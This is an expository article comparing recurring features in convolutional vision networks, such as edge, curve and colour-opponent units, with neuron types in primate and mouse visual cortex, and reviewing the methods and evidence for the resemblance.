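# Recurring features in vision networks compared with neuron types in the visual cortex

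## How each field establishes what a unit or neuron responds to

Convolutional neural networks are computer programs that learn to recognise the contents of images from large numbers of labelled examples. Researchers who study the units inside these networks keep finding the same few types, even in networks of different design. Some respond to an edge at a particular angle, some to one colour set against another, some to a curved line, and some to fine texture next to a smoother pattern. Several of them resemble neurons that physiologists have recorded in the visual systems of mice, cats and monkeys. The resemblance could reflect something general about learning to see, so that brains and networks that meet similar images develop similar parts, or it could amount to little more than a few pictures that look alike. Judging between these possibilities requires knowing how each field works out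 what a unit or neuron responds to, because their methods differ somewhat.

### Layers, channels and weights

A convolutional network processes an image in layers. The input is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. The first layer has a set of filters, each a small grid of numbers called weights. The network slides each filter across the image. At every position, it multiplies each weight by the pixel value underneath, adds up the products, and sets the total to zero if it is negative. One filter's results over the whole image form a map, or channel. Researchers often call a channel a "neuron", but "unit" is safer because it reserves "neuron" for living cells.

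The next layer repeats the operation with the first layer's channels in place of the colours, so each of its units has weights onto units in the first layer. An earlier unit excites a later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. Between some layers, a pooling step keeps only the strongest value in each small neighbourhood, which makes later units less sensitive to exact position. Training starts the weights at random and adjusts them over many images towards values that give the right labels.

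A filter three pixels wide and three high might have weights of +1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and −1 down the right. If bright pixels count as 1 and dark ones as 0, a patch with a bright left column and a dark right column gives a response of 3. When the boundary is turned by 45 degrees, so that only the upper left corner is bright, the response falls to 2. At 90 degrees, with bright above dark, the two columns cancel and the response is 0. These three responses are points on a tuning curve, which plots response against one controlled property of the stimulus, here orientation. The nine pixels are the filter's receptive field, the part of the image that can change its response. Units in a second layer with filters of the same size would have a receptive field of five by five pixels, and receptive fields keep growing with depth.

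### From the eye to V4

Tuning curves come from physiology. In the mid-twentieth century, Hubel and Wiesel found two major cell types in the primary visual cortex of cats (Lindsay, 2020, *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*). Simple cells fire most for a bar at a particular orientation and location, and less and less as the bar tilts away from that orientation. Complex cells also prefer an orientation but respond equally strongly to a bar at any of several nearby locations.

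These cells lie partway along the visual pathway, which the University of Oregon's textbook chapter *Vision* traces from the eye. Photoreceptors in the retina pass their signal to bipolar cells, which pass it to ganglion cells. The fibres of the ganglion cells leave the eye through the optic nerve and reach the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay in the thalamus. From there the signal travels to the primary visual cortex, V1. The online textbook chapter *Cortical Representation* gives roughly 150 million neurons for V1 and about a million for the geniculate nucleus.

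The ventral pathway, on which object recognition depends, runs from V1 through V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal cortex. According to *Visual Functions of Primate Area V4* (Pasupathy, Popovkina and Kim, 2020), V1 neurons encode local orientation and spatial frequency (how fine a pattern is), many V2 neurons may specialise in the statistical structure of textures, and V4 neurons combine tuning for form, texture, colour and depth. Receptive fields widen along this pathway. *How is visual salience computed in the brain?* reports that they reach up to a few degrees of visual angle in V4. The width of a thumb at arm's length is about two degrees.

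Much of the parallel between the visual cortex and a stack of network layers is there by design. In 1980 Fukushima turned Hubel and Wiesel's findings into a working model, the Neocognitron, which alternated simple-like and complex-like stages, and modern networks inherited this arrangement. Lindsay rightly concludes that receptive fields that grow with depth, or units that tolerate small shifts, cannot count as evidence that networks resemble brains, because engineers built in these properties. The evidence has to come from matches that nobody engineered, such as the pattern of weights in a filter after training. The cortex is also less strictly sequential than the stack. Pasupathy and colleagues note that the part of V4 serving central vision receives some input straight from V1, and that V4 sends signals back to both V1 and V2, whereas activity in a standard network flows one way.

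### The universality claim

The modern form of the question dates from March 2020, when Olah, Cammarata and colleagues made three claims in *Zoom In* that they labelled speculative. They had spent thousands of hours studying individual units, mostly in InceptionV1, a 2014 image-classification network with around 10,000 units. The first claim was that networks consist of features, which are properties of the image that a unit or combination of units responds to, and that people can study and understand these features. The second was that weights connect features into circuits, which people can also understand. The third, universality, was that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks."

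Olah and colleagues suggest that if universality holds in its strongest sense, researchers could draw up a kind of periodic table of visual features and reuse it on every new network. If it mostly fails, researchers would have to pick a few important networks and hope that these stop changing every year.

In 2020, Olah and colleagues showed curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors (units that respond to fine pattern on one side of the receptive field and coarse pattern on the other) in four networks: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They had also seen a couple of low-level features form in networks trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, instead of the usual ImageNet. They called this evidence "anecdotal" and said they had not yet done enough comparison to give confident answers. The introduction to the series in Distill, the online journal that published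 it, likewise presents the work as early-stage exploratory research.

Olah and colleagues were cautious because correlation is weak evidence that two units detect the same feature. Earlier researchers had found that units in different networks can be highly correlated. But a unit for fur texture and a unit for dog bodies will also be correlated over a set of photographs, even though they detect different things. Olah and colleagues wanted someone to characterise a feature properly, show that this feature and not merely a correlated one forms in many networks, and then show that the same weights build it each time.

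Olah and colleagues pointed out that curve detectors are also believed to exist in animals, and took this as a reason for optimism that universality might extend to brains. But a match with a known neuron type is weaker evidence, because anyone who looks through thousands of units with the physiologists' catalogue in mind will notice the familiar ones. So they give more weight to the possibility that a network feature no physiologist had described would later be found in an animal, which they say would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality. The reasoning seems sound, because nobody could have picked out the unit for its likeness to a known neuron, and the search in the animal could fail.

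Curve detectors could not serve as an example of a feature found in artificial networks before it was found in the brain, because physiologists had already found them in the animal visual cortex, as *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) acknowledges. High-low frequency detectors were a possible example, and some neuroscientists had suggested them to Olah and colleagues. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026), Ding, Tran and colleagues describe mouse V1 neurons that they consider a close parallel to these detectors.

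### Seven arguments about a unit

Researchers must establish what a unit does before they can compare it with a neuron. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that certain units detect curves, and intended the same kinds of argument to be used for other units.

Feature visualization starts from an arbitrary image and changes its pixels step by step to raise the unit's response. If this reliably produces a curve, then curves cause the unit to fire, since everything in the picture is there because it raised the response. Dataset examples come from running a large collection of photographs through the network and sorting them by response. Both the strongest and the moderate responses matter. For curve detectors, the photographs with moderate responses showed imperfect curves or curves at a slightly wrong angle, as one would expect from a real curve detector. Dataset examples also help reveal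 when a unit responds to several unrelated things, such as the InceptionV1 unit that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

For synthetic examples, researchers draw the stimuli themselves and vary orientation, curvature and background one at a time. This method is the closest to a physiologist's experiment. *Curve Detectors*, the later and fuller study, describes its synthetic tests as the most compelling evidence for the invariances it claims, meaning the changes to the image that don't affect the response. In joint tuning, researchers test a whole family of units together. As they rotate a photograph that excites one curve detector, that detector's response fades and the unit for the next orientation takes over, until the family has covered the full circle.

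The remaining three arguments use the weights. Researchers can check whether a unit's input weights amount to a method for detecting the feature. A curve detector in InceptionV1, for example, has positive weights from simpler curve units arranged along the path of the curve, and negative weights from those with the opposite orientation. Researchers can also look at the units it feeds, which for curve detectors include units for circles and spirals. Finally, they can replace the learned weights with ones set by hand according to the supposed method, and see whether the resulting unit behaves like the original. This is the most demanding of the seven arguments, because a wrong explanation should produce a unit that behaves differently.

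Olah and colleagues admit that, even with all these arguments together, a unit might still respond to some other kind of stimulus so rarely that no one has come across it.

### Recordings and digital twins

Because physiologists cannot read a neuron's weights, they traditionally place a fine electrode near the cell, show the animal stimuli chosen in advance, and count the cell's spikes (the brief electrical pulses by which it signals). Much of the skill lies in ruling out trivial explanations for the responses. For example, a V4 neuron that seems to prefer shapes with a sharp point at the upper right might only be more sensitive in that part of its receptive field. Pasupathy and colleagues describe a control that tests this by showing the same shapes at several positions in the receptive field. The response strength changes with position, but for many V4 neurons the preferred shape stays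 the same.

Calcium imaging records many more cells than electrodes do, thousands at a time. The neurons carry a protein that glows as calcium flows into an active cell, and a microscope films them. The glow is a slower and less direct signal than the spikes. With either technique, an animal will look at perhaps a few thousand images in a session, so the experimenter has to guess beforehand which kinds matter and will miss any preference for images outside the chosen set.

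*Letting the neural code speak* (2026) defines functional digital twins as deep learning models trained to predict how individual biological neurons respond to arbitrary images. They usually have a shared core, a convolutional network that turns the image into features, and a separate readout for each neuron that weights those features. Once the model predicts well, researchers can use it to run experiments that would take too long on the animal.

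Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, used a model of mouse V1 to generate images and tested them on the neurons it was fitted to. On the first day they showed 5,000 natural images to each of five awake mice, for half a second each, while imaging more than 2,000 neurons per mouse. They fitted a network with a three-layer core that also took account of eye position, pupil size and running. Its predictions reached 77.8 per cent of what the noise in the recordings allows. For 150 reliable and well-predicted neurons in each mouse, they started from a random image and altered it until the model's response stopped rising, which produced the neuron's most exciting input. On the following days they showed these images to the same neurons. In one mouse, 114 of 150 neurons responded more strongly to the synthetic image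 than to the best match among 5,000 new natural images, 52 of them by a statistically significant margin, while 11 significantly preferred the natural one.

Researchers find a neuron's most exciting input by feature visualization, with one extra step. They optimise the image on a model of the neuron, so the result remains a prediction until they show the image to the animal and record the neuron's response. A network unit needs no such check because researchers can optimise the image on the unit itself.

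Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, built a later, broader twin. They trained a shared core on about 66,000 neurons in eight mice watching more than 900 minutes of natural video, then froze it and fitted only the remaining parts to new mice. With 16 minutes of video from a new mouse, the model predicted responses to drifting striped patches, which were absent from its training, with a median correlation above 0.55, where 1 is the best a perfect model could do. They also showed the same synthetic stimuli to three mice and their twins, and compared the orientation, direction and position tuning of about 30,000 neurons with that of their simulated counterparts. This is the most important check for using the twin in place of the animal in a comparison with network units.

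The macaque V4 twin in *Integrative characterization of the topography of V4 neural codes using deep learning* (2025) predicts the average activity of patches of cortex 90 micrometres across, not of single neurons. In *Letting the neural code speak*, the models passed the accuracy threshold for 84 per cent of the recorded V1 neurons but only 52 per cent of those in V4. The V4 models also read their features from a network already trained on images, so the evidence is somewhat circular when the twin's preferences resemble a network's.

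### Three grades of match

Claims that a unit matches a neuron type vary widely in strength. The weakest is that the images that excite the unit look like the stimuli the neuron prefers. This resemblance is easy to find and useful as a lead. But two detectors can prefer the same image and respond differently to all others, as the fur unit and the dog unit do, and the person who picks the examples usually knows what they are hoping to see.

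A stricter comparison uses the same stimuli and scoring method for units and neurons, then compares their tuning curves or fitted preferences. A unit can fail this test if, for instance, it responds to the same curve at the same angle as the neuron but also responds to a straight line that the neuron does not respond to. A match on one property is little evidence of a match on another. Lindsay reports that comparisons using physiologists' measures found units and neurons similar in response sparseness and size tuning, but different in orientation tuning and object selectivity.

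A large network layer will contain a few units resembling almost anything, so even a unit that passes may be one in a thousand, and a handful of good matches could be luck. Testing for agreement of populations therefore means comparing whole distributions, such as the shares of V4 neurons and of a layer's units that prefer sharp convex corners over gentle ones. Matching proportions are much less likely to arise by chance.

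Researchers also often compare networks with the visual cortex by predicting each neuron's responses from a weighted mixture of a network's units. A 2014 study that Lindsay describes did this for neurons in V4 and inferotemporal cortex, and found that networks that recognised objects better also predicted the neurons' responses better. But a mixture of many units can reproduce a neuron's responses even when no single unit has the neuron's tuning.

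## Oriented edge filters and V1 simple cells

The resemblance between oriented edge filters and V1 simple cells is the oldest and best-supported parallel between vision networks and the visual cortex. Physiologists have measured simple cells precisely enough to describe their receptive fields with an equation, and modellers have spent decades looking for learning rules that produce the same fields from photographs.

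### Simple cells as filters

Hubel and Wiesel characterised simple and complex cells with moving bars of light. Later physiologists used random patterns such as white noise to reconstruct a detailed map of each cell's receptive field. According to *Covariance properties under natural image transformations for the generalised Gaussian derivative model*, these maps showed that most receptive fields in the retina and the lateral geniculate nucleus are circular, while simple cells in V1 have a strong preferred orientation.

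Researchers usually tell simple cells from complex cells by showing a drifting grating, a pattern of light and dark stripes that slides across the receptive field. A simple cell's firing rises and falls as each stripe passes, while a complex cell fires at a steadier rate. A cell counts as simple if the rhythmic part of its response is larger than the average response. Many V1 neurons fit neither description well, according to *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images*, and the classical models often fail to predict how those neurons respond to natural images.

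Simple cells are the easiest to compare with network units because they behave largely as linear filters. Like a filter in a network's first layer, a simple cell in effect takes a weighted sum of the light in its receptive field, so a map of its weights is directly comparable to a map of the filter's weights.

Most of these maps look like a small patch of stripes that fades out towards the edges. The Gabor function describes this pattern:

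h(x, y) = A · exp(−x²/(2w²) − y²/(2L²)) · cos(2πfx + φ)

Here x is the distance from the centre of the receptive field across the stripes, and y is the distance along them. Three further numbers give the position of the centre and the angle of the stripes. A is the strength of the response. The cosine produces the stripes, and f is their spatial frequency in cycles per degree of visual angle. The exponential makes them fade over a distance w across the stripes and L along them. The phase, φ, shifts the stripes relative to the centre. At a phase of 0, an excitatory stripe lies in the middle with an inhibitory stripe on each side, which matches a thin bright line. At 90 degrees, the centre falls on the border between an excitatory and an inhibitory stripe, which matches an edge.

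The product wf, which is the width measured in cycles, largely determines how striped the field looks. When wf is 0.5, the inhibitory stripes beside the centre have about 61 per cent of the central strength. When wf is 0.1, the Gaussian envelope has already fallen to about 4 per cent of its peak where the cosine first turns negative, so only a single blob remains.

### Edges from photographs

In 1996 Olshausen and Field showed that a learning procedure could arrive at fields of this kind with nothing but natural images to learn from. Their method, sparse coding, tries to rebuild each small patch of an image as a weighted sum of patterns from a learned set, using as little activity as possible. In the notation of Rehn and Sommer (2007), in *A network that uses few active neurones to code visual input*, the procedure minimises

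E = ½ Σ (pixel − rebuilt pixel)² + θ Σ f(b)

where b is the activity of a model neuron, f is a penalty that grows with activity, and θ sets how much the penalty counts against accuracy. For each patch, the procedure first finds the activities that make E smallest, and then alters the patterns slightly to reduce the remaining error. The patterns start out random. After many patches they become localised and oriented, like the receptive fields of simple cells, but only if the penalty is there.

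Researchers who study artificial networks have since borrowed the idea. Sparse autoencoders are networks trained to represent a layer's activity using a few directions from a large set, and *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) traces them back to this idea.

Other methods produce very similar filters. One is independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent components in images. Networks trained only to label photographs also develop oriented filters in their first layers, alongside filters for colour. *Nonlinear Hebbian learning as a unifying principle* (2016) offers an explanation for part of this agreement. It shows that sparse coding, independent component analysis and several models of plastic neurons are all versions of one type of rule, in which a connection changes according to its input and a nonlinear function of the neuron's output.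 A broad class of these rules produces oriented receptive fields when applied to natural images.

Many different learning rules would produce oriented edge filters, which makes it easier to believe that brains and networks both have them because of the structure of natural images. It also makes the filters poor evidence about how the brain learns.

### Ringach's comparison of whole populations

For some years the evidence consisted largely of pictures of learned filters that looked like simple cells. Ringach (2002), in *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields*, asked whether the learned filters and the cells had the same mixture of shapes. He recorded simple cells in V1 of anaesthetised macaques while showing rapid sequences of gratings that varied in orientation, spatial frequency and phase, and worked out each receptive field from the gratings that preceded the spikes.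 Tiny eye movements could have spoiled the maps, because a shift of a thirtieth of a degree would change the phase by 48 degrees for a typical cell. Ringach therefore kept only 70 of his 107 measurements, discarding the rest mostly for signs of instability.

Gabor functions fitted these receptive fields well. Ringach then plotted each cell by the width and length of its field in cycles (w and L, each multiplied by f), which do not depend on position, angle, overall size or phase. The cells fell roughly along a single curve, with blob-shaped fields that had little or no preference for orientation at one end and fields with several long stripes at the other.

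Ringach applied the same analysis to filters from independent component analysis and sparse coding. Sparse coding units compete with one another, so the pattern a unit contributes to the reconstructed image differs from the pattern that drives it. For sparse coding, he therefore used receptive fields that Olshausen had obtained by simulating a mapping experiment on the model.

The filters from independent component analysis nearly all landed in one small region of the plot, so they were nearly copies of a single shape at different sizes and angles. Those from sparse coding were more scattered. Both sets had more stripes than the receptive fields of real cells, and neither included many blob-shaped filters, although cells with blob-shaped receptive fields are common in macaque V1. The models matched the cells better on symmetry, with sparse coding favouring edge-like fields over line-like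 ones, as the sharply tuned neurons did.

The models' failure shows only when someone also counts the cells that have no counterpart in the model. A dozen striped filters printed next to a dozen striped cells would have looked like a good match. Comparisons like this could also hide mismatches for curve detectors or any other unit that resembles a neuron. Ringach still thought it premature to reject the theories, because their predictions depend on how the modellers prepare the images, which images they choose and which algorithm they use. He published his measurements so that others could test new models against them.

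The gap also appeared outside the two sets of filters he tested. *The two-dimensional Gabor function adapted to natural image statistics* (2013) fitted Gabor functions directly to natural images and predicted striped fields but no blobs.

### Sparse models that recover the blobs

Rehn and Sommer suspected that the sparseness penalty was the problem. Olshausen and Field's model penalizes the amount of activity, so many neurons can stay weakly active with little penalty. Rehn and Sommer call this soft sparseness. Their own model uses what they call hard sparseness. It applies the same penalty to each active neuron however strongly it fires, which keeps the number of active neurons small.

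Rehn and Sommer trained both models on 16-by-16-pixel patches of natural images and compared the results with 146 macaque V1 cells from Ringach's laboratory. The soft model again produced edge detectors and no blobs. The hard model produced blobs, edge detectors and receptive fields with many stripes, in a distribution close to that of the cells. Their explanation is that a neuron that is active for only a few patches learns from a small, tightly selected sample.

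The agreement is impressive, but it came after tuning. Rehn and Sommer tried several values of θ for each model and kept the one whose fields came closest to the biological data. They tuned both models this way, but only the hard one matched the data well. Their spot checks suggested that the result did not depend much on the exact value of θ.

It remained unclear whether the cortex could learn this way, because in these models the change at one connection depends on the activity and receptive fields of many other neurons, and a real synapse has no obvious way to receive that information. Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese (2011), in *A sparse coding model with synaptically local plasticity and spiking neurons*, built a network of 1,536 spiking units in which every change uses only information available at the connection or unit being changed. Each connection from the image changes according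 to its input and the spikes of the unit it feeds. Inhibition between two units strengthens when they fire together more often than the target rate of 0.05 spikes per image would imply. A unit's threshold rises when its average firing rate is above that target and otherwise falls. The network developed small unoriented fields, Gabor-like fields and elongated edge detectors, the same three classes that Zylberberg and colleagues describe in macaque V1.

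Zylberberg and colleagues note that soft sparseness can also give a range of shapes similar to that from hard sparseness if the model has at least four times as many neurons as the image has pixels, although nobody had compared that range with recordings quantitatively. The predicted shapes also depend on how the model combines patterns. *Are V1 Simple Cells Optimized for Visual Occlusions?* (Bornschein, Henniges and Lücke, 2013) compared the usual assumption that patterns add together with one in which a pattern can hide another, as objects do. Both models learned many Gabor-like fields, but their predicted receptive fields differed significantly. The blobs therefore rule out some models but don't identify which one the cortex uses.

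The biological measurements also vary between studies, so a model that matches one set could miss another. *Estimating receptive fields of simple and complex cells in early visual cortex* repeated Ringach's plot for cat neurons, with receptive fields estimated from responses to natural images. Cells with blob-like receptive fields followed the same curve as in the macaque data, but the more striped cells were scattered, and few or none were as striped as the most extreme macaque cells. The difference could come from the species or the stimuli, since sharply tuned neurons may respond strongly to gratings and only weakly to photographs.

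### Middle layers predict V1 best

If V1 neurons were only oriented filters, the first layer of a trained network should predict their responses best. Cadena, Denfield and colleagues (2019), in *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images*, tested this with VGG-19, an image-classification network with 16 convolutional layers. They recorded from two awake macaques that saw 1,450 natural images, and synthetic textures made from them, for 60 milliseconds each. For each of 166 reliable neurons, they fitted a weighted combination of the units in one layer and tested how well it predicted responses to new images. They scored each model by the share of explainable variance it captured, which excludes random variation between repeats of the same image.

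The first layer captured 31 per cent, and performance rose to 51.6 per cent at the fifth layer before declining. A bank of Gabor filters with simple-cell and complex-cell stages, the standard model of V1, reached 45.6 per cent. Cadena and colleagues also trained networks directly on the recordings, which captured 34.5 per cent with one convolutional layer and 49.8 per cent with three.

The first layer does worse partly because its filters are small. At the scale Cadena and colleagues used, its three-pixel-wide filters cover less than a tenth of a degree of visual angle, while fifth-layer units cover about 0.68 degrees, roughly the size expected for the recorded neurons. To check whether size explained the whole difference, they ran the images through the network at two other scales. The best layer shifted towards whichever had receptive fields of the right size, but no combination of layer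 and scale beat the fifth layer at the original scale. The fourth layer came close when the images were smaller, so the exact depth matters less than having several steps of processing.

The advantage that these steps give the network over the Gabor bank was unrelated to the cell's position between simple and complex or to the sharpness of its orientation tuning. Cadena and colleagues suggest that the Gabor bank lacks a general mechanism such as divisive normalisation, in which the activity of other neurons scales down a neuron's response. Richer filter shapes may also help. *Complexity and Diversity in Sparse Code Priors Improve Receptive Field Characterization* (2019) replaced Gabor filters with more varied sparse codes and obtained better models of macaque V1 neurons. Years later, *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* still uses the fifth layer of VGG-19 as the best earlier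 result on the same recordings.

Even so, the fifth layer left nearly half of the explainable variance unexplained, and its score is for combinations of units rather than single units.

### Scoring units on many V1 properties

A stricter comparison treats each unit as a single neuron. One group of modellers did this with 13 networks, including AlexNet, VGG and ResNet. A network's input has no inherent size in degrees of visual angle, so they tried four sizes for each network. Combining these with several early and middle layers gave 736 candidate models of V1. They showed the units the gratings and textures that physiologists had used, and sampled units at random, much as an electrode samples neurons.

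The comparison of network units with published measurements from macaque V1 covers 22 properties, including orientation selectivity, preferred spatial frequency, receptive field size and the suppression caused by stimuli around the field. For each property, the score depends on the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the units and the neurons. A score of 1 means the two populations differ no more than the results of two experiments on real neurons would.

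For every property, at least one candidate scored above 0.9, but no candidate matched them all. Some properties were hard to match together. For example, layers with the right distribution of receptive field sizes tended to do worse on one of the texture measures. The median score was 0.96 for preferred orientation but only 0.41 for the size of the suppressive surround.

The best network averaged 0.81 over all properties, while a classical model with Gabor filters, simple and complex cells and divisive normalisation averaged 0.90. The comparison somewhat favours the classical model, because the modellers had set its parameters from V1 data, whereas the networks had never been fitted to a neuron. The Gabor bank that Cadena and colleagues used scored only 0.70. At predicting recorded responses, the stronger classical model still beat the ordinary image-trained networks, by 0.40 to 0.36, but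 a network trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its images scored 0.43. Cadena and colleagues' conclusion that deep networks beat filter banks therefore depends partly on how carefully the filters are chosen.

Networks whose best layer scored higher on the V1 properties also tended to make object recognition errors more like people's. The correlation was 0.79 across 52 versions, but these were 13 networks at four image sizes each, so they were not independent. For orientation tuning alone, the correlation was negative.

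## Colour-opponent units and primate colour cells

The first layer of a trained image network usually contains coloured filters as well as oriented edge filters. Many of the coloured filters respond to one colour but not another. Monkeys have cells between the eye and the cortex that respond in much the same way. This parallel is harder to judge than the one between edge filters and simple cells because eyes and cameras measure colour differently, so a filter and a cell that both seem to compare red with green may be comparing different signals.

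### From cones to opponent cells

People and macaques see colour in daylight with three types of photoreceptor, the L, M and S cones, which absorb best at long, middle and short wavelengths (about 560, 530 and 450 nanometres). The visual system gets colour information by comparing cones of different types, because a single cone can respond equally to a dim light at its best wavelength and a brighter light at another. The L and M cones absorb nearly the same wavelengths, so their signals mostly rise and fall together. The sum of the two signals tracks brightness, and the small difference between them shows whether the light is reddish or greenish.

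One part of the spectrum excites a colour-opponent cell and another inhibits it. De Valois and colleagues described such cells in the monkey's lateral geniculate nucleus in 1966. According to *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning* (Harris, Mihai and Hare, 2020), De Valois's group sorted the cells broadly into red-green and blue-yellow types. This grouping seemed to fit Ewald Hering's older theory, which took these four hues as basic because none of them looks like a mixture of the others.

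Derrington, Krauskopf and Lennie (1984), in *Chromatic mechanisms in lateral geniculate nucleus of macaque*, replaced colour names with cone signals. Their method works for any cell that adds up its cone inputs linearly:

change in response = a·ΔL + b·ΔM + c·ΔS

Here ΔL, ΔM and ΔS are the changes in the three cone signals, and a, b and c are the cell's weights. For every such cell, some changes of light make the total zero and so produce no response. These silent changes form a plane in the three-dimensional space of lights, and the tilt of the plane gives the ratios of the weights. For example, a cell with weights 1, −1 and 0 does not respond when L and M rise by the same amount, or when only S changes.

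Most macaque geniculate cells lie close to one of three directions in this space. Some respond to the difference between L and M, others respond to the difference between S and a combination of L and M, and a third population adds L and M and so responds to luminance. The two colour axes do not match Hering's hues. The L-minus-M axis runs roughly from pink to blue-green, and the S axis from violet to a yellowish green. For this reason Harris and colleagues think "cone opponent" best describes these early cells.

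### Single- and double-opponent cells in V1

*Cortical Double-Opponent Cells in Color Perception* describes two kinds of colour-responsive neuron in V1. Single-opponent cells, one of the two kinds, compare cone types as geniculate cells do and respond best to coarse patterns of colour, below 0.5 cycles per degree. At that frequency, a red stripe and a green stripe together are about as wide as a thumb at arm's length. A large patch of a single colour drives these cells well, so they can signal the colour of a surface.

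Double-opponent cells signal colour edges because they are opponent in space as well as colour. In one part of the receptive field, L cones excite the cell and M cones inhibit it, and in the neighbouring part the reverse happens. A uniform red field excites the cell through one part and inhibits it through the other, so the two effects nearly cancel. A border with red on the first part and green on the second excites the cell through both, and it fires strongly. The review *The physiology and psychophysics of the color-form relationship* puts double-opponent cells at 30 per cent of the V1 population. Most of them are as selective for orientation and spatial frequency in pure colour patterns as in black-and-white ones.

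Physiologists have also used the term "double-opponent" for cells whose receptive fields have a different shape. Livingstone and Hubel described double-opponent cells with no preferred orientation in small patches of V1 that stain for the enzyme cytochrome oxidase, and Conway and Livingstone mapped receptive fields that were roughly circular. Network units with a red centre and a green surround therefore resemble these cells, while coloured edge filters resemble a different set of reported cells.

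Single-opponent and double-opponent cells respond differently when the light changes. Evening sun adds red to everything in view. A single-opponent cell with an L-minus-M preference responds to this as it would to a redder object. In a balanced double-opponent cell, most of the change cancels because both halves of the receptive field receive it. Double-opponent cells probably help people see a lemon as yellow at both noon and dusk.

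*On the Color Vision of Deep Neural Networks* (Flachot, 2022) summarises recordings in which cells in the geniculate nucleus prefer hues along the two colour axes, V1 cells prefer a wider range, and V2 cells favour no axis. Any comparison with networks therefore needs to specify the stage of the primate visual system.

### A red-minus-green filter is not an L-minus-M cell

A network receives red, green and blue pixel values, which modellers often use to stand for the signals of the three cone types. For example, *Normative theory of visual receptive fields* treats L, M and S as basically corresponding to red, green and blue. Converting between the two systems shows that they differ substantially.

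Let R, G and B be the intensities of the red, green and blue light from an ordinary computer display that follows the sRGB standard. Combining the standard matrix from sRGB to the CIE colour coordinates with the Hunt–Pointer–Estévez matrix for cones, and scaling the result so that full white gives each cone a signal of 1, gives approximately:

L = 0.31R + 0.64G + 0.05B

M = 0.15R + 0.76G + 0.09B

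S = 0.02R + 0.11G + 0.87B

The display's green light drives the L cones twice as strongly as its red light does, so it is misleading to call L the "red" cone. Subtracting the second line from the first gives the pixel weights of an L-minus-M cell:

L − M = 0.16R − 0.12G − 0.04B

Dividing this by 0.16, so that pure red gives a response of 1, yields R − 0.75G − 0.25B. The table compares it with a plain red-minus-green filter.

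| Colour on screen | R − G filter | L − M cell (scaled) |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 1 |
| Yellow | 0 | 0.25 |
| Green | −1 | −0.75 |
| Cyan | −1 | −1 |
| Blue | 0 | −0.25 |
| Magenta | 1 | 0.75 |
| White | 0 | 0 |

The filter gives the same response to blue, yellow and white, whereas blue inhibits the L-minus-M cell and yellow excites it. Cyan inhibits the cell most, which agrees with physiologists who call these cells red–cyan instead of red–green.

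The conversion also works in the other direction. Solving the three equations for the cone weights of the pixel filter gives:

R − G = 6.5L − 6.9M + 0.3S

This unit resembles an L-minus-M cell and would respond like one to many stimuli. But S signals on a screen vary far more than the difference between L and M. From yellow to blue, S rises from 0.13 to 0.87, while L − M only falls from 0.04 to −0.04. Even the unit's small S weight is therefore enough to cancel the response that an L-minus-M cell has to blue. A feature visualization in red and green would not reveal this difference. Finding it would require measuring the unit's responses to lights defined by their effect on the cones.

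Image files store light intensities on a compressed scale, so no fixed set of cone weights describes a filter that works on stored pixels. If the red light from a surface has an intensity of 0.2 and the green 0.1, the stored values differ by about 0.14. When the illumination becomes four times as strong, the L-minus-M difference quadruples, but the stored difference rises only to 0.24. The compressed scale may still be closer to the eye's signals than raw intensity is, because cones also adapt to the prevailing light.

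The eye also samples colour differently from a network, because each point on the retina has only one cone, whereas a network has all three colour values at every pixel. Near the centre of gaze, the centre of a midget ganglion cell's receptive field gets input from a single cone. (Midget cells are the most common type of output cell in the primate retina.) The cell therefore compares L or M with the mixture of cones around it, even if its wiring does not select for cone type. Farther out, where the centre pools several cones, recordings have found midget cells without opponency. Some of the opponency between L and M in primates may therefore be a by-product of sampling, whereas in a network it has to come from the learned weights.

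### Colour filters in the early layers

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, sorted the first 1,056 units of that network into families. They report that the first layer of every vision model they had examined consisted mostly of Gabor filters and colour-contrast detectors, which respond where one colour meets a nearly complementary one, such as blue and yellow. These filters are messier in InceptionV1 than in other networks, which they tentatively attribute to the training methods of 2014.

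The second layer has colour-contrast units that tolerate more change in the stimulus, much as complex cells tolerate a shift of an edge. The third layer has colour centre-surround units, which respond to one colour in the middle and another around it. Olah and colleagues found black-and-white detectors in the fourth layer. Nearly all the large weights onto these detectors are negative and come from colour units, so the detectors fire when no colour is present. From this layer on, many colour units compare a colour with the absence of colour instead of with its complement. The fifth layer still has colour centre-surround units, along with boundary detectors that combine a change of colour with other cues and largely ignore which colour is on which side.

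In InceptionV1, oriented filters come first and colour centre-surround units follow two layers later, whereas in primates round receptive fields come before oriented ones. This difference in order is informative even though the unit families were working categories and some units received only a few minutes of attention.

In pictures of the first layer of AlexNet, a vision network from 2012, fine stripes are mostly grey, and coloured filters are mostly broad blobs or wide bands. Flachot measured this division between coloured and colourless filters in a study he first published with Karl Gegenfurtner in 2018. They trained 34 new copies of AlexNet and added the existing one, which gave 35 networks with 96 first-layer filters each. They described colours using the principal components of the training photographs' pixels, which are the directions along which the pixels vary most. For each filter,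 they found the direction in this colour space that produced the strongest response and measured its angle from the plane of pure colour. The angle ranges from 0 degrees for a filter that responds only to colour to 90 degrees for one that responds only to light and dark.

Roughly half of the filters were close to pure colour, and the rest were close to pure luminance. Across all 35 networks, the colour filters clustered on two perpendicular axes. Flachot compares these with the axes of the geniculate nucleus, which also help remove the correlation between the cone signals. Both systems turn three overlapping measurements into less redundant ones, but the particular colours of their axes are less comparable, because one set comes from cones and the other from pixels. The clusters were also broad and showed clearly only when he pooled the networks. In any single network, the early filters are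 tuned to a wide range of hues, while the geniculate axes are distinct in the macaque.

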